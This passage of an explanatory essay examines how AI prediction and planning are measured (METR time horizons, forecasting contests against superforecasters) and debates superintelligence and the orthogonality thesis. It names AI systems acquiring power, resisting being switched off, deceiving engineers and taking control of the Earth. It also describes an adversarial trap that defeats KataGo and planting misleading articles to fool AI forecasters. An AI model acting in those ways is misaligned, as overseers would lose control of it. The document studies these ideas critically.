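In these formal problems, every action has exactly the result the description gives, so the planner has nothing to predict. Real projects usually require prediction as well.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task they can complete, mostly in software. It records how long skilled people take on each task, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve for each system showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the system's "50% time horizon".

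A system with a time horizon of two hours would fail at half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though it might finish one in ten minutes. The horizon therefore doesn't measure how long the system can work without help. If a project needed ten of these two-hour tasks and any failure ruined it, the system would complete about one project in a thousand, assuming the failures were independent.

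*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimates a horizon of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, for which it could give only a lower bound of 16 hours.

METR says time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Finding a system's limit requires tasks that it sometimes fails, and few of METR's tasks take people that long. Once a system succeeds at nearly everything, a couple of extra failures among the longest tasks can change the estimate by many hours. The estimate also becomes more sensitive to the statistical method. In March, METR corrected an assumption in its method, and the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20% although the models' answers hadn't changed. In June,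 it said its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

METR's results are good evidence that AI systems can now carry out much longer software projects than they could in 2023, but they can't show how long a project the best systems can complete. It is also unclear how much of the improvement is in planning. If a person spends three hours of a four-hour task reading about an unfamiliar file format, a model that has already learned the format may need to plan only the remaining hour of work.

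### Forecasting against experts

Forecasting future events is one of the cleanest tests available because a language model can't have already read the answer, such as the result of an upcoming election, as it may have with the solution to a software task. Some researchers instead test models on past events and try to hide the results from them. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the results often leaks into such tests, and cautions against trusting claims of expert-level forecasting based on them.

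The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test with two types of question. "Dataset" questions, such as whether a share price will have risen by a certain date, come automatically from published statistics. "Market" questions come from websites where people bet on or forecast events. The institute compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records.

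In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines forecasts from several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events, whereas dataset questions favour whoever can look up the most figures.

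A weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, while the AI systems answered later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems were competing with old forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair. The institute itself says its method of comparing scores across different questions becomes less reliable with time, and it planned to bring the superforecasters back in autumn 2026.

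The forecasting website Metaculus avoids this problem by giving the same questions to AI systems, or "bots", and to ten professional forecasters in the same season. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. It then combines the forecasts of ten leading bots and compares them with the combined forecasts of the professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores since 2024:

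| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, this score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means that the bots gave that outcome roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it about 0.3% less. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer's about 93% of the time.

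That doesn't prove the teams are equal, because there were only 99 questions in spring and the results were consistent with anything from a lead of about 2 points for the bots to one of about 5 for the professionals. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. The bots were ahead on questions that asked for a number and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though Metaculus warns against relying much on such small samples.

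Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. In summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the result applies to the best AI forecasters, not typical ones.

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition open to anyone, for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil, whether American states or EU countries would restrict data centres, and whether an outbreak of hantavirus linked to a cruise ship would spread beyond its passengers. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.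 It beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the best forecasters in the world, which may be why a bot could win it while professionals kept the top four places in the other competition. The scoring also rewards being close to the right answer for as long as possible, so part of the bot's advantage may come from being able to check the news at any hour. That is useful to anyone who wants forecasts, but it isn't what most people mean by better judgement.

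A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) that he thinks judgement matters less than he used to believe. He says that people often rely on it only because proper analysis would take too long, and that an AI system can do a week's worth of his research in half an hour. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters to learn the Pope's travel plans for another. He adds that AI forecasters still sometimes misapply probability, trust their own reasoning too much or miss connections that other forecasters make.

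### What the forecasts leave out

An AI forecaster can also do well by borrowing other people's forecasts. ForecastBench's market questions come with the price on the betting or forecasting website ten days before the forecasts are due, which works as a forecast made by a crowd. A writer using the name Dominus calculated what this price is worth. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, uses ForecastBench's own index, on which perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering "50%" scores 50:

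| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The basic models would have scored higher by copying the price than they did with their own forecasts. They had none of the research tools that Cassi's system uses, which partly explains why they scored only 51.5 without the price. But about three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard also scored no higher than someone who copied the price.

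Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and that none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. The comparison makes the entries look slightly worse than they were, because it uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, and the price supplied with the questions was ten days older. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did beat the market when tested alone. Testing them alone is reasonable because other people had singled them out before Dominus did the analysis. His work is an unreviewed forum post, but he gives his method and uses public data.

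The superforecasters also saw the market price, so the comparison between them and Cassi is fair in this respect. The price matters more for judging how general the AI systems' skill is. A company that wants to know whether its new product will sell has no betting market to consult, and an AI forecaster's record on questions with a market price is weaker evidence of how well it will do without one.

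Planning depends on conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if someone takes a given action. A traveller deciding whether to take the train needs to predict how the trip would go by train and by car. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts consulted for the article thought the systems would improve gradually but were still worse at conditional forecasting than the best superforecasters. The institute was preparing a new test.

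Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show a planner what an action would change. Yellow fingers help to predict lung cancer, but cleaning them won't prevent it. A forecasting tournament can't measure an action's effect just by waiting for the outcome, because nobody will see what would have happened without the action. A randomised trial can measure the effect, so predicting the results of planned trials would be a good test for AI forecasters.

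Forecasts about the distant future are hard to test because nobody can score them for years. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a system built by the company FutureSearch estimated a 7% chance that Americans will catch half as many colds and similar infections by 2040. It spent five minutes on the question, launching several helper programs and reading about vaccines and air cleaning. Its reasons were sensible, such as that more than 200 viruses cause colds. But even once the outcome is known, one result will be little evidence of the system's skill. The Cup covers only about four months, so it doesn't test forecasts this long. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people are still better at forecasting over periods of years, although he says AI systems haven't been around long enough to test this properly.

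### Beaten by a weak opponent

None of these tests uses problems chosen to make the system fail, and such problems can defeat even a very strong system. Computers have played Go better than any person since 2016, and few people would have doubted that they could plan on a Go board. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by having it play KataGo repeatedly and rewarding it for winning. It eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

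Amateurs could beat the second program, but it could trap KataGo. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The program placed a small group where KataGo was strong, let KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then slowly surrounded the ring. A reasonably good human player would see the danger and save the ring, but KataGo usually kept predicting with high confidence that it would win until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, learned the trap and won 14 of 15 games against a top program in 2023 without a computer's help during play. The same trap worked on other Go programs.

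KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), by Tom Tseng and colleagues, tested this defence and two others. One was to train KataGo over several rounds, in which an attacker learned to beat it and KataGo then learned to resist the attacker. The other was to train a Go program with a different type of neural network. The defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91% of games against the developers' version, 81% against the version trained over several rounds and 78% against the program with the different network.

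A person who lost to the trap would probably look out for it in the next game. KataGo doesn't learn between games, so it will lose the same way until someone retrains it. Even retraining on many examples didn't teach it to recognise the danger in general. Chollet's emphasis on efficient learning seems right in this case. Language models may have an advantage because someone can explain a trap to them in a sentence, and researchers could test whether that is enough for them to avoid it.

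Nobody has shown that AI planners or forecasters have a weakness as serious as KataGo's, but the tests they have passed weren't designed to find one. Corrêa and colleagues generated their problems at random, and Metaculus doesn't choose questions to trick bots. Once people rely on AI forecasts, others will have reasons to interfere with them. For example, a company could publish false reports for the bots to read to make a rival look close to bankruptcy. Researchers could run a better test by paying one team to plant misleading articles in the material that forecasters search, then comparing how much accuracy the AI systems and the professionals lose.

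These systems are far more general than Deep Blue was. Nobody built Gemini 3.1 Pro to run lifts or make sandwiches, and models of the same type forecast elections and oil prices. Generality does not guarantee reliability, though, and the usual measures of intelligence may not reveal whether a system is reliable. The Legg–Hutter measure averages an agent's success over every environment. Opponents who know KataGo's weakness appear in very few of those environments, so the weakness would barely lower its score, even though KataGo would probably lose to any of them.

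## Whether superhuman prediction and planning would amount to superintelligence

Engineers may one day remove weaknesses like KataGo's and build a machine that forecasts and plans better than any person. Anyone who defines intelligence as skill at prediction and planning has a short argument for calling this machine a superintelligence:

1. Intelligence is skill at prediction and planning.
2. The machine is more skilled at both than any human.
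3. So the machine is more intelligent than any human, which makes it a superintelligence.

Even if the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires an intellect that "greatly" exceeds human performance, so a machine that forecast 1% better than the best person wouldn't meet it.

A more common mistake is to use "skill" in different senses in different premises. The definition is about prediction and planning in general, but the evidence that a machine is superhuman usually comes from particular tasks. For example, the forum post *Is Superintelligence Here Already?* points out that the program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without human help, and infers that AI has already far surpassed our intelligence. But AlphaZero could not plan anything outside those games, such as a trip.

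### A calculator, a chess program and the stock market

AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* points out that if "superintelligence" only means exceeding human intelligence, a calculator qualifies, because it does arithmetic far better than any person. Those who define intelligence as the ability to predict and plan can easily answer this, because a calculator multiplying 17 by 23 isn't assigning probabilities to anything or looking for a way to reach a goal.

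In the 1870s, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, designed a machine that predicted the tides by using wheels and pulleys to add up the effects of the Moon and the Sun. It could forecast high water months ahead, and did so better than a sailor could by judgement, but nobody would call it a superintelligence.

Stockfish, a leading chess program, is the equivalent case for planning. *If Anyone Builds It* counts it as doing the work of intelligence in the narrow domain of chess, where it wins whatever a human opponent tries, "short of turning Stockfish off". Stockfish can't prevent that because it represents only the board.

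Yudkowsky and Soares also count the stock market as a narrow predictor. If investors expect a company to report good results tomorrow, its share price is already high today. Anyone who spots a mistake in a price can make money by trading on it, and their trades help correct the price. Hardly anyone can price most shares more accurately than the market does. Warren Buffett made $12 billion in six years by investing in Bank of America when its shares were cheap, but he was right about one company among a huge number.

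The market also shows that a superhuman predictor may still know little. Suppose a share costs $100 today, and tomorrow it has a 60% chance of rising by $1 and a 40% chance of falling by $1.50. The average change is zero, so $100 is the best single estimate of tomorrow's price on average, although the price will be either $101 or $98.50.

Yudkowsky and Soares credit the market only with prediction. A review of their book, Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, argues that markets also steer. When people expect a copper shortage, the price rises, so miners dig more and builders use less. Nobody designed this system or fully understands or controls it, yet the reviewer says it has brought unprecedented prosperity rather than catastrophe.

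One reply is that a superintelligence needs breadth, and setting prices is only one kind of task. The reviewer could answer that a market economy also designs vaccines and builds airliners. But it can do so only because it contains people who can, and it serves human wants, imperfectly, because it depends on what people will pay for. The example therefore shows that superhuman prediction and steering needn't be dangerous, but it is weak evidence about a machine that could do all this work without people and whose goals didn't come from them.

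The reviewer also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building their conclusion into their definition of intelligence. If intelligence includes steering, every sufficiently intelligent system shapes the world by definition, even though an economist can understand markets without directing them. But the definition only affects what we call a machine that predicts and doesn't steer, not what any machine does. The reviewer adds that language models only predict, and that companies turn them into agents by adding traditional software that plans. This is no longer a good description, if it ever was, because language models can now solve difficult planning problems without any other software.

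### How much breadth, and compared with whom

The usual definitions of superintelligence require breadth but don't specify exactly how much. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* defines a superintelligence as a system that exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. Bostrom's wording is "virtually all domains of interest". Applying either definition requires a list of domains.

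Suppose the list is mathematics, programming, forecasting and comforting the bereaved, and a machine is better than people at everything except the last. It leads in 75% of the domains. If someone divides mathematics into 17 branches, the list has 20 entries and the machine, with no new abilities, leads in 95% of them, which sounds like "nearly all".

Requiring the machine to win in every domain would avoid the counting, but then one trivial human advantage would disqualify it. The economist Noah Smith gives a good reason not to be so strict in *Superintelligence is already here, today*, a 2026 essay from his newsletter Noahpinion. He says that chimpanzees beat humans at working memory and game theory, and that his rabbit can tell sounds apart better than he can. Nobody concludes from this that humans aren't truly intelligent, and these animals' advantages didn't stop humans from taking over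 the planet.

This suggests choosing the list to fit the question. People who worry that AI could seize power would include computer security, persuasion and manufacturing, and could leave out recommending films. Someone who wants to know whether AI will replace teachers needs a different list. Each list would then be justified, but a machine could count as a superintelligence by one list and not by another.

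The definitions also leave open whether to compare the machine with one person or with many. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as collective systems. Weyl has a point if the standard is a single person, as it was for Good, because a company can design every part of an airliner and no individual could. But a machine might be better than each of us at everything and still fall short of all of humanity working together, just as one brilliant engineer can't replace ten thousand ordinary ones.

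### The claim that superintelligence is already here

Smith thinks today's AI is already superintelligent. By 2021, he argues, computers could remember and calculate far better than people, but they were poor at language and at reasoning with concepts. Language models have since added these abilities at roughly the human level. A machine with both sets of abilities can read an entire scientific literature in a few minutes, be an expert in many subjects at once, and work without sleep. On this view, human-level reasoning is enough for superintelligence when it is combined with a computer's speed and memory.

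Smith's best evidence comes from mathematics. Paul Erdős left about 1,179 conjectures, and mathematicians have settled around 41% of them. In the months before Smith wrote, AI tools helped reclassify about 100 as solved. They mostly did this by finding relevant published results, but in at least two cases a language model produced an original proof with little human help. The mathematician Terence Tao explains that AI systems can go through a thousand problems and pick out the dozen easiest, which people wouldn't bother to do.

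Smith also describes an experiment in which GPT-5 controlled an automated biology laboratory. It proposed experiments and used the results to choose the next ones, and it cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. A commentator he quotes says that the system tested 6,000 combinations in each round, while a researcher might test 20 to 30 in a good month. At that rate, a researcher would need about 17 to 25 years to complete one round.

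That is impressive planning, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 chose its experiments better than a good biologist with the same laboratory would have, because the comparison is between GPT-5 with an automated laboratory and a person working at a bench. Smith's wider argument has a similar weakness, since we should compare today's AI with a person who also has a computer. In the 1970s, mathematicians proved the four-colour theorem by having a computer check a very large number of cases, and nobody called the mathematicians and their computer a superintelligence. Perfect memory and fast arithmetic are much less of an advantage over a person with a computer, though the AI can still read and reason about far more text in an hour.

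Smith's case doesn't show that AI is superintelligent by Bostrom's definition. Smith says that AI's scientific reasoning is only as good as a fairly smart human's, that people remain better at some things, and that it isn't yet clear whether AI has sped up science. AI systems have improved since he wrote, and by summer 2026 the leading forecasting bots together did about as well as a team of professionals, but that is still far from greatly exceeding them.

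The people with the most reason to announce a superintelligence have usually described it as still to come. Scientific American reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have predicted it within the coming years. Whether AI has reached even general intelligence is disputed. ARC Prize, for instance, doesn't credit GPT-6 Astra with it, despite the model's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

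Smith fairly objects that benchmarks for general intelligence concentrate on what computers couldn't do in 2021, so they ignore the abilities in which machines had already overtaken humans. Including those abilities would give a more accurate picture of what AI can do and raise the machines' total score, but it wouldn't remove any advantage humans still have.

### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

If a machine did become superhuman at a wide enough range of tasks, would it still be possible for it to pursue a pointless goal? Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who warn about superintelligence need two different meanings of "intelligence" to get this result. They set out the usual argument as follows:

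- **The singularity claim:** people could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
- **The orthogonality thesis:** any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
- **The conclusion:** superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity's existence.

Müller and Cannon think each premise is true when read charitably, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the singularity claim, it means the kind of intelligence people have, only more of it, which they call "general intelligence". In the orthogonality thesis, it means skill at finding means to a given goal, which they call "instrumental intelligence". If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because the argument treats these two meanings as one.

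To repair the argument, its defenders must use one meaning throughout. Müller and Cannon think both options fail:

| Meaning of "intelligence" | Would humans lose control? | Could it go with any goal? |
|---|---|---|
| General | Plausible | Doubtful, because such a machine could reconsider its goals |
| Instrumental | Doubtful, because such a machine might know only one game | Plausible |

People can reflect on their goals and change them. Even someone brought up to care only about counting sand might come to think it was a waste of time. A machine that greatly exceeded human general intelligence should be able to do this too, so we can't assume it would keep its original goal.

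Systems with superhuman instrumental intelligence already exist and threaten nobody. AlphaGo, for example, plays Go but has no information about the world beyond its board. To become dangerous, a game-playing program would have to take account of things outside the game. Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that tries to get more computing power and a secure electricity supply because they would help it play better. Müller and Cannon say that moving between narrow and wide "frames" like this belongs to general intelligence. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide that the point is for them both to enjoy it, and let the child win.

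Müller and Cannon then imagine a much more powerful AlphaGo. In the usual story, it can work out that it will lose if someone switches it off, or that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, but it can't work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. They think this limit is arbitrary, and ask why a machine that can realise so much about what is relevant to winning would never realise that it should reconsider whether to win.

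They consider two ways of defending the line. The first is that no goal may really be better than any other, so there would be nothing for the machine to realise. They reply that anyone who relies on this should say so and argue for it. The second is that the machine might know its goal was bad but feel no motivation to change it. They think this is possible but would need a separate defence. They also accept that a purely instrumental AI could do very serious damage without being a general superintelligence.

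### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the distinction in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that all intelligence is instrumental, since he can't think of any aspect of it that wouldn't serve some goal.

He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, because it has to exceed us in ethical reasoning, among other domains. But like Bostrom, he thinks it would rarely change that goal, since it would judge any change by its current goal. In the one exception he describes, a more powerful AI captures a machine whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. The captor threatens to smash the machine and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine makes preserving ecosystems its goal instead. If the machine agrees, the captor will make 10¹⁷ paperclips. The machine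 rewrites its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

Häggström then distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. An intelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but the more intelligent the machine is, the less likely it is to believe this. Similarly, the Go machine can consider whether killing everyone would be bad, other things being equal. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the correct answer is no.

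This works only if "bad" has no meaning independent of the machine's goal, as Häggström recognises. If there are moral facts, the machine might discover that killing everyone is wrong. For the discovery to make it safe, though, three disputed philosophical claims must all be true:

- There are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

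Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If each claim had an even chance of being true, independently of the others, the combination would have a probability of one in eight. Häggström is sceptical of the combination but accepts that most of his reasoning fails if it is true.

People might not be safe even from a machine that acted morally. Häggström cites a passage in which Bostrom imagines that morality requires as much pleasure as possible. Such a machine would then have reason to turn all matter, including us, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggests a compromise that would keep the Milky Way for humans and other animals and let the machine convert almost everything else.

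Häggström also reports Stuart Armstrong's suggestion that there may be possibilities between the two positions. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a machine that reflects on its goal could settle on almost any goal, whereas if the Tall Order is right, it will always settle on the same one. But there might instead be a few dozen goals a machine could settle on, some much better for us than others, and the one it reached would depend on the goal it started with.

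### Which step carries the dispute

Müller and Cannon's argument depends on the claim that a machine able to look beyond its immediate task would also be able, and inclined, to revise its final goal. Without this claim, "intelligence" can mean broad instrumental skill in both premises of the argument they criticize, with no change of meaning between them.

Their examples count against the claim. They contrast a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes and may accept losing the battle to win the war. The general revises many intermediate goals, but always in order to win the war. The example doesn't require her to ask whether the war is worth fighting. Similarly, the adult who lets a child win at chess gives up winning for another goal the adult already has.

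AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has one of the two abilities without the other. It considers every computable environment, which is about as wide a frame as possible, but never reconsiders its goal of getting reward. Müller and Cannon could say that AIXI therefore lacks general intelligence. But then they would be counting the ability to revise goals as part of general intelligence, and they would have to explain why a machine needs this ability to escape human control. A machine that can break into computers, deceive engineers and run factories would be hard to control even if it never reconsidered its goals.

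Nobody can build AIXI, so it can't show what real machines will be like. Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that humans, the clearest example of general intelligence, reconsider their goals. But humans are only one species and have many conflicting desires. Häggström suggests that we change our goals so readily partly because we don't know clearly what we want. If so, our flexibility may not be a sign of intelligence, and a machine with a single clear goal might not share it.

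Häggström therefore has the stronger argument about control, and broad enough skill at prediction and planning would be the kind of intelligence the singularity claim requires. It is less clear whether such a machine would meet Bostrom's definition. If ethics is a domain of interest, the machine must reason about it much better than we do, and good forecasts and plans can't establish that it does, as the sand counter case showed.

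### Very different minds, and limits to prediction

In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?* (2012), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that the measure suits minds far beyond ours. He had himself proposed a definition of intelligence close to Legg and Hutter's, and he agrees that prediction and reward matter a great deal in human life. But he thinks a superintelligent mind might not experience time as a line from past to future, and prediction might then matter less to it. He also wonders whether maximising reward is a habit of young minds that live with scarcity. He suggests that it might make no sense to describe a mind like the intelligent ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* in terms of reward.

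Goertzel calls these thoughts speculative. They are a reason not to treat a low score as proof of stupidity, since a mind like the ocean might do badly at forecasting because it ignored the questions. But they give us little reason to distrust a high score, because a machine that answers our questions about next year better than we can is good at prediction, however it experiences time.

He also quotes Matt Mahoney's comment that evolution, humanity and the internet already exceed a human brain in knowledge and computing power, though their intelligence doesn't seem related to prediction. Humanity is a poor example, because people working together forecast eclipses and epidemics. Evolution is a better one, but defenders of the definition can deny that it is intelligent.

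Other critics think intelligence may not be able to rise far above the human level. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reports an argument by Anderson and Lawrence that the world's complexity limits how much anyone can predict, and so how intelligent anything can be. Lawrence points out that uncertainty grows quickly as forecasters look further ahead. If the error in a weather forecast doubled every two days, a machine that measured today's weather 1,000 times more precisely than we do could forecast only about 20 days further ahead with the same accuracy.

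Reason's reviewer makes a similar point about societies and markets, and concludes that an AI trying to steer civilisation would face much the same uncertainty as human planners. But a planner can often manage without a long forecast. The chess engine Stockfish chooses a new move after each reply, so it doesn't have to predict exactly what its opponent will do. A farmer who can't predict next month's rain can dig a reservoir. So even if limits on prediction keep a machine's forecasting scores close to ours, it may still be able to plan much better than we do.

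### Forecasting what a system can do, and ranking minds

Calling a machine a superintelligence may be a forecast of what it can do to the world. On the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* explains this with the chess engine Stockfish 17. They can't predict its moves, because they would have to play as well as it does, but they can easily predict that it will beat them. They expect that as AI that plans in the real world gets smarter, it will likewise become harder to predict what it will do but easier to predict that it will achieve its goals.

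A record of superhuman prediction and planning is good evidence for such a forecast if the tests included the kinds of obstacles the machine will meet. The best Go programs, for example, had superhuman records, but an amateur who knew the right trap could still beat them.

The forecast also depends on what the machine has access to. Smith bets that AI could take control of the Earth now if it had three things: permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and a fully automated supply chain for making more AI. He may be wrong about how much would be enough, but he is right to list conditions. Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, describes the systems Yudkowsky fears as so much smarter than humans that we can't hope to contain them. If that were the definition, a machine could become a superintelligence without any change in its abilities, because someone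 left a laboratory's network unguarded. It is clearer to use "superintelligence" for the machine's abilities and to estimate separately whether anyone could contain it.

People also use the word "superintelligence" to rank minds. Smith (2026) does this in the title of another essay, *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, and forecasts in the subtitle that humanity's destiny is mostly out of our hands. He begins with his pet rabbit, which bit his finger by accident, and remarks that a tiger would have killed him. A tiger is more dangerous than a rabbit because it is stronger, whichever animal is cleverer. Similarly, someone could expect a machine to outmanoeuvre every government without thinking it had the greater mind.

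Ranking a machine's intelligence takes more evidence than forecasting that it will win. A general preparing to defend a city doesn't care whether the enemy's planning machine learned its skills from ten examples or ten billion, but Chollet would need to know before calling it intelligent. Aristotle would want to know what it was planning for before calling it wise.

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, distrusts the word "superintelligence" because of who uses it. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay Noema published in December 2025, he calls the warnings of people building the technology "politics masked as predictions". He argues that by warning of a catastrophe, AI companies present themselves as humanity's guardians, which helps them attract investment and avoid regulation. Meanwhile, governments pay less attention to harms that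 AI already causes, such as algorithms dictating warehouse workers' every movement.

A company's stake in a forecast is a good reason to have someone else check it, but it doesn't make the forecast false. O'Sullivan also says that researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-twentieth century. Those failed predictions are a good reason to distrust new predictions of when it will arrive, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the results of tests that machines have now passed.

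He is more persuasive when he says that these forecasts, unlike forecasts of an eclipse, can help bring about what they predict, because they attract money and researchers to companies that are trying to build a superintelligence. We therefore shouldn't treat its arrival as something that will happen whatever people decide.

O'Sullivan prefers to think of intelligence as bound to particular places and communities, rather than as an ability to optimise everything. On that view, it makes little sense to ask whether a machine has a greater mind than any human. But the warehouse workers could still ask how a new scheduling system would affect their injury rates. The answer would depend on how well the system plans, what its owners tell it to aim for and whether anyone can overrule it.
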